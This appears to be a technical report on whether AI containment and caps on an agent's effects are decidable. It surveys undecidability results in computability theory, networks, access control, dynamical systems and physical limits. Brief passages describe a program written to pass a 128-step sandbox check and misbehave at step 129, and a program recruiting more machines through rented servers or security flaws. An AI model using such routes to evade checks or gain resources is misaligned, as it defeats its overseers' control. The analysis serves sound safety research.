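The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It defines containment as a control strategy that stops a machine from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to determine whether a given program will do harm on a given input. The paper considers a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and, if T halts, does something explicitly harmful. Predicting whether this program does harm means predicting whether T halts on I, which no procedure can do for every T and I.

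To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input includes the state of the world, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable. In this report's terms, the machine is open, because the program it runs can arrive as part of its input.

Their definition of containment also requires the strategy to allow everything harmless, so a box that blocks all output does not qualify, even though it prevents harm through that output. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best achievable result in practice is a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must always return yes or no. A sound checker that may refuse harmless programs can avoid dangerous errors altogether, although it will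 reject some useful programs.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that such conclusions rely too heavily on Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only what a machine computes, but many properties people care about also depend on how the machine computes it. Fox calls any set of machines a trait. For example, the machines with exactly ten states form a trait, which is easy to check by counting states. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this trait because two machines can compute the same function with different numbers of states.

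Fox argues that intelligence is also outside the theorem, because it depends partly on speed. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to give each of the same answers. Containment may be outside the theorem too. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and return the same harmless answer as a machine that never wrote it. Both machines compute the same function, but anyone watching the first machine's tape would learn the secret. Fox therefore considers it an open question whether containment is decidable.

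The objection succeeds against part of the 2021 paper. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can always tell whether a machine is superintelligent, and that step fails if intelligence depends on speed. But they prove their result about harm directly from the halting problem. Fox also acknowledges that a trait outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable, and running time is an example.

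*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) takes the opposite view from Fox and treats the relevant safety properties as purely a matter of input and output. Neither view is quite right for gain, which depends on every action a program takes through its actuators, not just its final answer, but doesn't depend on how the program is written.

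Fox's objection does not apply to the direct reduction for gain, because the reduction does not refer to the function that a program computes. However, the reduction requires the simulation of M to have no effect of its own. Keeping M away from the actuators ensures this when effects are measured in messages or in machines switched on. The proof fails when effects are measured in joules, because an endless simulation uses electricity without limit even if the actuators never come on.

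The proof can be repaired by using a different environment, in which an input of N characters makes the computer run M for N steps. This computation alone uses energy proportional to N, so its gain stays below some constant. If M has halted by then, the computer releases a further N² joules, and the gain is at least N joules per character. So even with the electricity for the computation included, the environment has a gain bound exactly when M never halts.

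### One method for all systems, or a proof about one

Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of questions, so the term doesn't apply to a single environment. If the question is whether one particular payroll system has a gain bound, either a procedure that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. Finding out which one is the hard part, but the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out.

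The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argued against Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the lack of a general procedure doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be willing to run any program, since its designers could build it to refuse some.

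The five-state Busy Beaver proof shows how far individual proofs can go. Its deciders were sound but incomplete, and people dealt with the few remaining machines one at a time.

For some individual systems, a particular set of axioms cannot prove a bound that exists. Suppose an environment switches on its actuators only if the 748-state machine described earlier finds a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the environment has a gain bound, but ZF cannot prove it. Stronger axioms can, though the owner then has to trust them. The example is contrived, and nobody would build a practical payroll system this way.

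How much the theorem matters in practice depends on who chooses the environment. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that we fortunately don't have to work out how to control an arbitrary, highly intelligent machine. People design the machines, so they can choose ones they understand. Someone who designs an environment can likewise look for one with a proven gain bound and reject the rest. A person who sets a cap for an agent on the internet has much less choice, because other people wrote most of the software there without aiming to make such proofs easy.

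Software also changes, and a proof about one version does not cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita shows that no procedure can always tell in advance whether a safety property will still hold after a system modifies itself. An owner can still require a new proof before each update, but must then reject every update that lacks one, including some that would have been harmless.

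## The same limit in networks, access rights and switched systems

In the proofs so far, some part of the environment can run an arbitrary program. Using only simpler parts, such as firewalls, amplifiers and lists of permissions, often doesn't avoid the problem. Simple parts can carry out a computation together if something in the system, such as a queue of messages or a list of users, can grow without limit. But the feature responsible is easier to find in a simple system, and removing it usually makes the question decidable.

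### Transducers

A finite-state transducer is a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one letter at a time and writes zero or more letters for each letter it reads. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, studied how much a small change in the input can change the output. They call a transducer T *K-robust* if, for any two inputs s and t that are a finite distance apart,

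d_out(T(s), T(t)) ≤ K × d_in(s, t)

Here d_in and d_out are chosen measures of difference, such as the number of positions at which two strings differ. If s is the input that would have arrived without an agent and t is the input that arrives with one, then K bounds the gain on the agent's changes.

One of the paper's examples is a transducer that behaves like a latch. It turns aaaa into aaaa but baaa into bbbb, so changing the first letter of the input changes all four letters of the output. Changing the first letter of an input with k + 1 letters changes k + 1 letters of output, and inputs can be any length, so the transducer isn't K-robust for any K. A transducer that swaps every a with a b is 1-robust.

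These two cases are easy, but no procedure can determine for every transducer whether it is K-robust, even for K = 1. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of pairs from a given list of word pairs spells the same string on the left as on the right. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), taking the first and then the second gives abb on both sides. No procedure can solve every such problem, and Rote (2024) notes in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* that this is true even for lists of five pairs.

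Henzinger and colleagues turn each puzzle into a transducer that reads a sequence of pair numbers, all tagged "left" or all tagged "right", and writes the corresponding words followed by an end marker. They compare two inputs that differ only in their tags. The input distance is the total length of the words on both sides, plus one for the end marker. The output distance adds 2 for each position where the two outputs have the same letter and 1 where they differ or one has ended.

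In the example, the input distance is 7. Both outputs are abb followed by an end marker, so the output distance is 8 and the transducer isn't 1-robust. Taking the pairs in the opposite order gives bba and bab, and the output distance is 6. In general, the output distance exceeds the input distance exactly when the two sides match completely, so a procedure for checking 1-robustness would solve Post's problem. The output measure is artificial because it treats matching letters as further apart than different ones. The proof therefore doesn't settle the question for a more natural measure, such as the number of changed letters.

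The two outputs are hard to compare because one can get ahead of the other without limit, for example when one side writes five letters while the other writes one. If the output always stays within a fixed distance of the input, Henzinger and colleagues show that K-robustness can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This covers any deterministic transducer that writes exactly one letter for each letter it reads, as long as the distance measures are simple enough. A given K can also be checked for a wider class of transducers if there is a fixed limit on how much the input may change, much like a cap on an agent's input.

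It can be easier to tell whether any K exists than to check a particular one. Henzinger and colleagues show that the existence of a K is decidable for transducers that read finite strings, with distances that add up position by position. If no K works, the transducer, processing two inputs side by side, has a loop that it can repeat any number of times, increasing the output difference each time. If there is no such loop, a procedure can calculate a K that works. The owner can therefore always get a valid bound if one exists, but has no general way to find out whether a tighter bound would also hold.

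### Switched linear systems

The state of a switched linear system is a list of numbers. At each step, something outside the system chooses one matrix from a finite set and multiplies the state by it. Suppose an amplifier has two channels and two settings. Setting A sends channel 2's signal, doubled, to channel 1 and silences channel 2. Setting B sends channel 1's signal, doubled, to channel 2 and silences channel 1. Leaving the amplifier on either setting for two steps silences both channels. Alternating between the settings doubles the signal at every step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times as strong.

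The input here is the initial disturbance, and the effect is the largest size the state ever reaches. A sequence of settings multiplies the disturbance by a product of matrices. The norm of a product, written ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a starting state. A gain bound therefore exists exactly when some number G is at least the norm of every product, of any length and in any order.

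The *joint spectral radius*, ρ, measures the fastest possible growth per step:

ρ = lim (k → ∞) max ‖A_k … A_2 A_1‖^(1/k)

The maximum is over all sequences of k matrices from the set. In the amplifier, k steps can multiply a signal by at most 2ᵏ, so ρ is 2. If ρ is below 1, every disturbance dies away and a gain bound exists, while if ρ is above 1, there is no bound. If ρ is 1, a bound may or may not exist. For example, a system that keeps adding its second number to its first has a ρ of 1 but no gain bound, because it goes from (0, 1) to (t, 1) in t steps.

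*The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that no procedure can always tell whether the products are bounded, or whether ρ is at most 1, even for sets of only two matrices. The proof starts from a probabilistic automaton, a finite-state device that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. No procedure can always tell whether some string of letters gives such a device a probability above a given threshold, say 1/2, of ending in an accepting state.

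Each letter corresponds to a matrix of probabilities. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix, which doubles the amount in accepting states, returns it to the start, and discards the rest. If some string succeeds with probability 0.6, each round of running that string and restarting multiplies the starting amount by 1.2, so after 100 rounds it is about 83 million times as large. If no string succeeds with probability above 1/2, no round can increase the amount, and all products of the matrices stay bounded. A standard construction then replaces all these matrices with two larger ones.

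Blondel and Tsitsiklis complained that they could not find a complete published proof of the theorem about automata. Rote traces the theorem to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969 and says the literature almost always credits it to someone else. He also gives several self-contained proofs, one about three pages long, and strengthens the result about ρ by showing that it still holds for two matrices whose entries are all positive.

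The result holds even when the probabilities are far apart. In one of Rote's constructions, either some string succeeds with probability above 99%, or no string succeeds with probability above 1%. With a threshold of 1/2, a round either almost doubles the starting amount or nearly wipes it out. The question is still undecidable because there is no computable limit on the length of the successful string. A round that takes a billion steps to double a disturbance has a growth factor of only about 1.0000000007 per step, which is very hard to distinguish from 1.

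If all the entries are whole numbers, boundedness becomes decidable. Only finitely many whole-number matrices of a given size have entries within a given limit, so the products are bounded exactly when there are finitely many distinct products, and a known procedure can check that. Other questions about whole-number matrices remain undecidable. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can always tell whether a given set of 2 × 2 whole-number matrices has a product equal to zero. A zero product would mean that some sequence of switches removes every disturbance completely. The proof uses 5,799 matrices, all but one of them fixed in advance. The result had been known since 1970 for 3 × 3 and larger matrices.

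An approximation is often enough in practice. *Computationally Efficient Approximations of the Joint Spectral Radius* (Blondel and Nesterov, 2008) gives a method that runs in polynomial time once the number of matrices and the desired accuracy are fixed. For two matrices, even the first step gives an estimate r that places the joint spectral radius ρ between about 0.71r and r. An estimate of 0.9 proves that a gain bound exists, and an estimate of 1.5 proves that none does, because ρ must then be at least 1.06. An estimate of 1.2 is inconclusive, so a more accurate one is needed. Increasing the accuracy eventually settles every case except ρ = 1, where the calculation may never finish.

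The time needed to approximate ρ rises quickly with the accuracy required. Blondel and Nesterov show that no method can run in time polynomial in both the size of the matrices and the accuracy unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Still, a designer who requires a margin, such as ρ below 0.9, can avoid the cases that might never be settled. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) notes that most existing methods are designed to find bounds on ρ for this reason.

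In 2008 it was still unknown whether any procedure could always decide if ρ is strictly below 1. One would exist if the conjecture that the fastest growth always comes from repeating some finite pattern of switches were true. But Bousch and Mairesse disproved it in 2002 for every matrix size above 1 × 1, as *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (2026) recounts.

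Limiting each variable doesn't remove the difficulty either. In a saturated linear system, any variable that would go beyond a fixed limit stays at the limit. No procedure can always tell whether all disturbances in such a system eventually die away. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends this known result to model-predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. The state of a saturated system can never exceed a known size, but a disturbance that never dies away can still have an unlimited total effect over time, for example in joules.

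### Networks of firewalls and load balancers

Computer networks contain many devices that inspect, block or redirect packets travelling between hosts. Velner, Alpernas and colleagues (2016), in *Some Complexity Results for Stateful Network Verification*, call these devices middleboxes and estimate that they make up about a third of a modern company network. Many middleboxes remember earlier traffic. For example, some firewalls let an outside computer send packets in only after a computer inside has sent it one.

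Velner and colleagues model each middlebox as a finite-state transducer, so its memory is fixed. They mainly ask whether a network guarantees *isolation*, meaning that certain hosts can never receive certain packets. A related question is whether a cap on packets holds across the whole network. Suppose a load balancer splits the traffic from host A to host B evenly between two routes, and each route has a device that lets through at most 100 packets. B can receive 200 packets even though each device enforces its own limit correctly.

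Isolation is undecidable if packets arrive in the order they were sent and a channel can hold any number of them. The proof uses a network that imitates a machine with two counters, which the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can. The network needs only three middleboxes, which forward packets without changing their headers, and no packet travels in a loop. The channels provide the unlimited memory, because a queue of waiting packets can store a number of any size.

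Packet order matters because it lets the network detect an empty queue. If a marker packet joins the back of a queue and later comes out at the front, every packet that was ahead of it must have gone. If packets can overtake each other, the marker's arrival doesn't show that the earlier packets have gone, and the network can no longer test a counter for zero in this way.

Velner and colleagues therefore let packets arrive in any order, which makes isolation decidable. The method is sound because every sequence of events that can happen with ordered packets can also happen without the ordering rule. It may give false alarms about networks that are safe only because packets arrive in order. Velner and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, since packets in real networks can take different routes and most software already allows for that.

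The unordered problem is *EXPSPACE-complete*. This means that a procedure can solve it with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. If the memory needed doubled with each extra device, for example, ten more devices would require about a thousand times as much. No cleverer algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, but restrictions on the middleboxes can:

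| How a middlebox may behave | Example | Difficulty of checking isolation, ignoring packet order |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour never changes | Switch with a fixed access list | Polynomial time |
| Past traffic can only make it forward more | Firewall that learns which outsiders to trust | Polynomial time |
| It never returns to an earlier behaviour | Switch that learns where each host is | coNP-complete |
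| Any finite-state behaviour | Load balancer that uses its outputs in turn | EXPSPACE-complete |

In the coNP-complete case, any violation has a fairly short example that is easy to check, though finding it may take a long time. For networks in the first two rows, ignoring packet order does not change the answer, so it causes no false alarms.

The worst case didn't arise in three small tests by Velner and colleagues. Their tool took 30 milliseconds to check a network with a load balancer and two rate limiters, 0.2 seconds for a firewall with a cache, and 3 seconds for a data centre with several customers. These times are for simplified models that leave out packet contents, timeouts and the ends of sessions. Real middleboxes can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

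In this model, the hosts may send any of their permitted packets at any time. The guarantee about which packets reach the other end of the network therefore holds whatever programs the hosts run, even if the hosts are general-purpose computers. But it doesn't cover what the receiving computer does with those packets.

### Access rights

A cap on an agent's own resources does little good if the agent can acquire the right to use other people's. In the mid-1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *On Protection in Operating Systems* represented such rights as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object, for example own, read, write or execute it.

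A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs one or more basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, if Sam owns a file, one command adds "read" to Joe's cell for that file.

The *safety* question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that didn't already have it. If the right is permission to spend from an account or run programs on a server, this is close to asking what resources an agent could gain. But it covers only whether the agent could acquire the right, not how much it could then spend.

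Harrison and colleagues deliberately left general-purpose computation out of their model, but showed that its table of access rights can imitate any Turing machine. A chain of subjects, each of which owns the next, represents the tape. Each subject represents one square and has a right over itself that represents the symbol in that square. The subject at the head's position has another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones. If the head moves past the end of the tape, the command also creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state, so safety is undecidable.

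The proof depends on being able to create new subjects without limit. If the numbers of subjects and objects are fixed, only finitely many tables are possible, and a procedure can in principle search them all. Harrison and colleagues also found that the problem is decidable when new subjects are allowed but every command performs only one basic operation. The shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right then destroys nothing and creates at most one subject and one other object. With two subjects, no files and four kinds of right, it has fewer than about 10¹⁵ steps, so the search is finite but could be very long. Harrison and colleagues didn't consider this case realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

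The take-grant model, developed around the same time, has a fixed set of rules. A subject with a "take" right over another can copy any of the other's rights, and a subject with a "grant" right over another can give the other any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects with any rights over them. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that, under these rules, the safety question can be answered in time proportional to the number of subjects, objects and rights.

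When everything in the system is a subject, the test is simple. Ann can obtain a right if somebody already has it and a chain of take and grant rights connects the two of them, whichever way each right points. Suppose Bob can read a file and has a take right over Ann, while Ann has no rights over Bob. Ann creates a new subject, N, with take and grant rights over it. Bob takes the grant right over N from Ann and uses it to give N the right to read the file. Ann then takes that right from N. The model assumes that Bob cooperates, so the test finds the worst case.

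Many later writers took the undecidability result to apply to ordinary file permissions. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call this a myth. In discretionary access control, the owner of a resource decides who else may use it. The model of Harrison and colleagues can represent many systems that don't work this way, so undecidability in the model doesn't show that safety is undecidable in discretionary systems. The model also has no natural way to express some discretionary rules, such as a rule that every object must have exactly one owner.

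Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, which they believe was the first discretionary scheme. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than the cube of the system's size. Apart from some simple cases, it checks whether an untrusted subject already has the right in a form that it can pass on, and whether an untrusted subject owns the object, its owner, or any owner further up the chain.

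The chain also helps to explain a mistake in the original analysis, which Li and other researchers had pointed out in an earlier paper. Harrison and colleagues recommended deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking safety, since they would not leak a right themselves. But other subjects may still be able to use them as intermediaries. In the Graham-Denning scheme, whoever destroys a subject inherits the objects it owned, so an untrusted program that owns a trusted one could destroy it, inherit its files and give away access to them. Deleting the trusted program before the analysis would hide this route.

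Harrison and colleagues warned that their result doesn't rule out safety proofs for particular systems. They hoped others would find useful classes of systems for which the safety question is decidable. Take-grant and Graham-Denning are two examples.

These algorithms determine who could acquire a right, but an agent may not need the right itself. If a payment service has the right to spend from an account and accepts instructions from the agent, the agent may be able to move the money without any change to its own row in the table. Whether it can do so depends on how the service's software responds to its input, so Rice's theorem applies again.

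## The reply that real machines are finite and noisy

Every impossibility proof so far relies on something unlimited, such as endless memory, queues of any length or exact real numbers. Real machines have finite memory and limited speed, and random disturbances blur the quantities they store. These facts do imply correct bounds on amplification, but the bounds may be too large to protect anyone.

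### A finite machine has to repeat itself

A machine with m bits of memory, counting all storage from registers to disks, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it follows fixed rules and gets no further input, each state determines the next. Within 2ᵐ steps it either halts or returns to an earlier state and then loops forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such machines, in principle, by running the machine for 2ᵐ steps and checking whether it has halted.

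Whether a gain bound exists is also decidable. Suppose a machine stays idle until input arrives, reads it one bit at a time, and sends at most one pulse per step. If the machine returns to an earlier state without reading anything in between, it is stuck in a loop. If it can reach such a loop that includes a pulse, the effect is unlimited and no G exists. Otherwise it sends at most 2ᵐ pulses after each bit it reads, so G = 2ᵐ is a bound. A search through the machine's finitely many states shows which case applies.

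A limit on memory can settle the case of the program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the program stores its numbers in 32 bits and stops at the largest even number that fits, 4,294,967,294. Mathematicians have checked far beyond that and found no counterexample, so the safe stays closed. If the program kept counting instead, the safe could open. In many programming languages, a 32-bit counter that passes its maximum goes back to 0, which is not the sum of two primes.

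### How fast actuators can act

Another bound doesn't require anyone to look at the program. If N machines can each make at most r actions per second, then in T seconds

actions ≤ N × r × T

A thousand machines that can each take ten actions a second can take at most 864 million a day, whatever programs they run, even programs that nobody can analyse. The five-state Busy Beaver champion sends 47,176,870 pulses if it pulses at every step, but a computer limited to ten pulses a second would need about 55 days to send them. On the same computer, the six-state record holder would send at most 864,000 pulses a day.

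The formula is most useful when the actuators are few and slow. A printer that prints 30 sheets a minute can print at most 43,200 sheets a day, whatever program drives it. If its tray holds 500 sheets and nobody refills it, it can print only 500.

A limit on the number of actions limits harm only if there is also a limit on what each action can do. A single bank transfer can move any amount the account holds, so the formula alone doesn't limit how much money the thousand machines can move. If the bank limits each transfer to $100, they can move at most $86.4 billion a day.

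### Physical limits on computation

Faster hardware raises r, but physics limits how far. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the limits for a one-kilogram computer. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If it occupied one litre, it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

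Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. Since the Big Bang, it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or on about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information.

The six-state record holder takes 60 bits to describe and runs for vastly more than 10¹²⁰ steps. No physical computer could complete more than a negligible fraction of them. So the rapid growth of A(n), the largest effect of any halting program of n bits, matters in practice only for very short programs. Beyond about 60 bits, the hardware limits the effect, and program length hardly matters.

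*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) disputes that energy alone limits the speed of computation. The energy formula limits how quickly a system can change into a state completely distinguishable from its current one. In Jordan's design for a quantum computer, a broad wave represents the progress of the calculation, and the whole calculation passes through only about three completely distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. The number of operations per second can therefore be arbitrarily large relative to the energy. But the design requires about one extra quantum bit for every operation. Jordan concludes that a speed limit depends on further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

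### What noise does to stored information

Some of the systems in earlier sections were not built like computers. Moore's particle bouncing between mirrors, for example, stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of its position. An endless tape needs endless digits, each representing a smaller distance than the last. If random disturbances move the particle by a thousandth of a millimetre, they destroy every digit that represents a smaller distance.

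*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, 2012) shows that even a small amount of noise destroys a system's ability to simulate arbitrary Turing machines. Noise makes the system harder to predict in the short term but can make its long-term statistics easy to compute.

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, turned this into a general claim about physical systems. They define a system's memory, M, as the largest amount of information that its state at one step can carry over to the next. Suppose the state is a point on a line of length 1, and noise moves it by about ε at every step. Points much closer together than ε are impossible to tell apart one step later, so there are about 1/ε distinguishable positions. Up to a constant factor, this gives

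M ≈ log₂(1/ε)

If ε is a millionth, M is about 20 bits, and halving the noise adds only one bit. In *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018) estimate that a system whose state has d coordinates instead of one has about (1/ε)ᵈ distinguishable states, which makes the memory d times as large.

The original Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can. The *space-bounded* version adds that a system with M bits of memory, however long it runs, can compute only what a Turing machine could compute with memory polynomial in M, such as M² or M³ bits. Quantum computers would not be an exception, because an ordinary computer can simulate one using roughly the square of the quantum computer's memory.

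The thesis is a postulate, but Braverman and colleagues prove parts of it. If a system stays within a bounded region and noise affects every step, a computer can work out its possible long-term statistics, such as the fraction of time it spends in each part of the region. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and a smooth enough rule of motion, the calculation needs very little memory. This memory bound is close to the best possible, because a noisy system can reliably simulate a computer with about log₂(1/ε) bits. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), researchers have proved the thesis for several classes of noisy systems in bounded regions.

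These theorems are about predicting a system, and a predictable system can still do a lot of damage. Gaussian noise has a small chance of producing a jump of any size, so it will eventually carry the system into every part of its region. If one part triggers an actuator, the actuator will eventually fire, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. The theorems would let an engineer calculate how often this happens on average, but they don't make it happen less often.

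### Systems that tolerate small errors

Engineers often want to know whether a system can ever get from one state to another, for example from normal operation to a state in which every actuator is on. No procedure can always answer this *reachability* question, because some systems can simulate Turing machines. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) studies what changes if the system tolerates small errors. At every step, the state may be off by up to some amount ε in the least convenient direction, so the errors don't have to be random.

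A system is *robust* if every target that it cannot reach without errors also stays out of reach when the errors are small enough. A system that is not robust may have a target that it never reaches without errors but could reach with arbitrarily small ones.

Two searches together can decide whether a robust system in a bounded region reaches a target. One follows the exact system and stops if it reaches the target. The other divides the region into small cubes and works out which cubes the system could move between if it made small errors. If no chain of cubes leads to the target, the system cannot reach it. Otherwise, the search repeats with smaller cubes. One search must eventually succeed, so reachability is decidable.

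| System | Can it get from one given state to another? |
|---|---|
| No conditions | Undecidable |
| Robust | Decidable |
| Robust to errors of a known size, with the further conditions below | PSPACE-complete |

In the last row, errors of some known size must never change the answer. That size may shrink as the descriptions of the two states get longer, but the number of digits needed to write it can grow only polynomially with their length. The region must be a box with rational corners. The rule for each step must be computable in polynomial time, and a step may increase the distance between two nearby states by at most a fixed factor.

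*PSPACE-complete* means that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any other problem solvable this way. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, and Blanc proves that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE.

The proof constructs a computer that works despite errors. The contents of S squares of tape are encoded as a number in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3, with zeros for blanks at the end. If all four digits were used, different tapes could give the same number, since 0.0333… equals 0.1 in base 4. With only 1 and 3, the numbers for two different tapes are at least 1/4^(S+1) apart. Errors much smaller than this gap don't change what the computer does next. But the gap shrinks towards zero as S grows, so no fixed error tolerance is compatible with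 an endless tape. This is why undecidability does not occur in robust systems, even though they can still carry out finite computations.

### Decidable questions that nobody can answer in time

A machine with one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Even 50 bytes give more states than the 10¹²⁰ operations the universe can have performed. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. At one state per operation, they could go through every state of a machine with 94 bits of memory, just under 12 bytes, in a year.

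The gain bound from counting states is just as impractical. For the one-kilobyte machine, the bound is G = 2⁸¹⁹², which allows up to about 10²⁴⁶⁶ pulses per bit of input.

Nobody has to check the states one by one, of course. A proof that a payroll system makes one payment per record covers all its states at once. But no shortcut works for every program. Pérez-Acle, whose theorem about rulebooks appeared earlier, also proves this for programs with a time limit. Suppose a checker has to decide whether a program will open a safe within T steps. It could simply run the program for T steps, but a faster method would be better. Take any checker that is supposed to be right about every program, and write a program that does the following:

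1. It runs the checker on its own text, with the same limit T.
2. If the checker approves the program, it opens the safe.
3. If the checker rejects it, it does nothing and stops.

If the checker returns its answer early enough to leave time for the last step, the answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore use up the program's time, which takes roughly T steps, up to a constant factor. The program can be short because it contains only the checker, some fixed extra code and the number T, and even a limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 binary digits to write. To exceed a claimed bound on gain, the program can send more pulses than the bound allows instead of opening the safe, as long as T leaves enough time to send them.

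Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right in every test. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, were always wrong.

The theorem also applies to machines with m bits of memory and no time limit, since 2ᵐ steps are enough to determine what they do. A checker that is always right about them needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case. It also needs more than roughly m bits of memory. If it used much less, a program could contain the checker, fit within m bits, and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A laptop therefore cannot run a perfect checker for all the programs that fit on an identical laptop.

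A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run while a monitor blocks forbidden operations. Another consequence is that if inspecting a program beforehand must always give the right answer, then in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox, apart from a constant factor. A faster inspection must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

These are worst cases, and most programs are easier to check. In Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. Typical unsafe programs broke the rule within the first six steps. But the programs that an agent sends to other computers are not a random sample, and someone who wants to get past a 128-step test can write a program that doesn't break the rule until step 129.

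### Why noise does not stop digital computers

The argument from noise works best against systems that store a lot of information in one physical quantity, which digital computers avoid. Lloyd notes that a conventional computer uses billions of electrons to store a single bit, and that this redundancy makes it reliable. If a few electrons are out of place, the bit still reads as 0 or 1, much as small errors leave the tapes in Blanc's proof unchanged.

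Error-correcting codes add further protection. The simplest stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only about three times in a million. As Reilly and Lloyd explain, error correction allows arbitrarily long computations in spite of noise, as long as the computer has a continuing supply of energy. The energy needed grows with the length of the computation, because removing each bit of error takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A modern transistor already uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, tens of thousands of times as much, so this minimum is not a practical obstacle to correcting errors.

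The type of noise affects how fully a machine can be protected from it. If no disturbance exceeds a certain size, a machine can avoid all mistakes by keeping its states far enough apart. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports that systems with bounded noise can recognise every pattern that a device with finite memory can, such as "the message began with a 0". With Gaussian noise they cannot, because a rare large jump can always erase what the system has stored, and in a long enough message this will happen. In practice, error correction can make such failures so rare that the computer wears out before one occurs.

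Noise limits the memory of each part, but not the number of parts. Ten components that each store 20 bits can store 200 bits together. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception when they discuss a system that performs universal computation despite noise. The system moves in an unbounded space, so it has infinitely many states that remain distinguishable despite the noise, and its memory is infinite. For a digital computer, M is essentially the number of bits it can store, so the thesis adds little to the observation that the computer has finitely many states.

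### When programs can recruit more machines

Counting states works only if the amount of memory is fixed, and the rate formula works only if the number of machines, N, is fixed. Both conditions are reasonable for an isolated computer. On an open network, a program may be able to gain memory and machines by renting servers, or by copying itself to other people's computers through a security flaw.

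Suppose a program starts on one machine that performs ten actions a second. If it stays there, it performs at most 864,000 actions in a day. If every machine it controls recruits one more each hour, the program has about 8.4 million machines in the last hour of the day and performs about 604 billion actions in total. The rate formula is still correct if N is the final number of machines, but the owner of the first machine cannot know that number in advance.

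Computer scientists study a version of this problem called parameterised verification, where the task is to prove that a system of identical processes is safe however many it contains. As *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) recounts, Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that this is undecidable in general, even if each process has only finitely many states.

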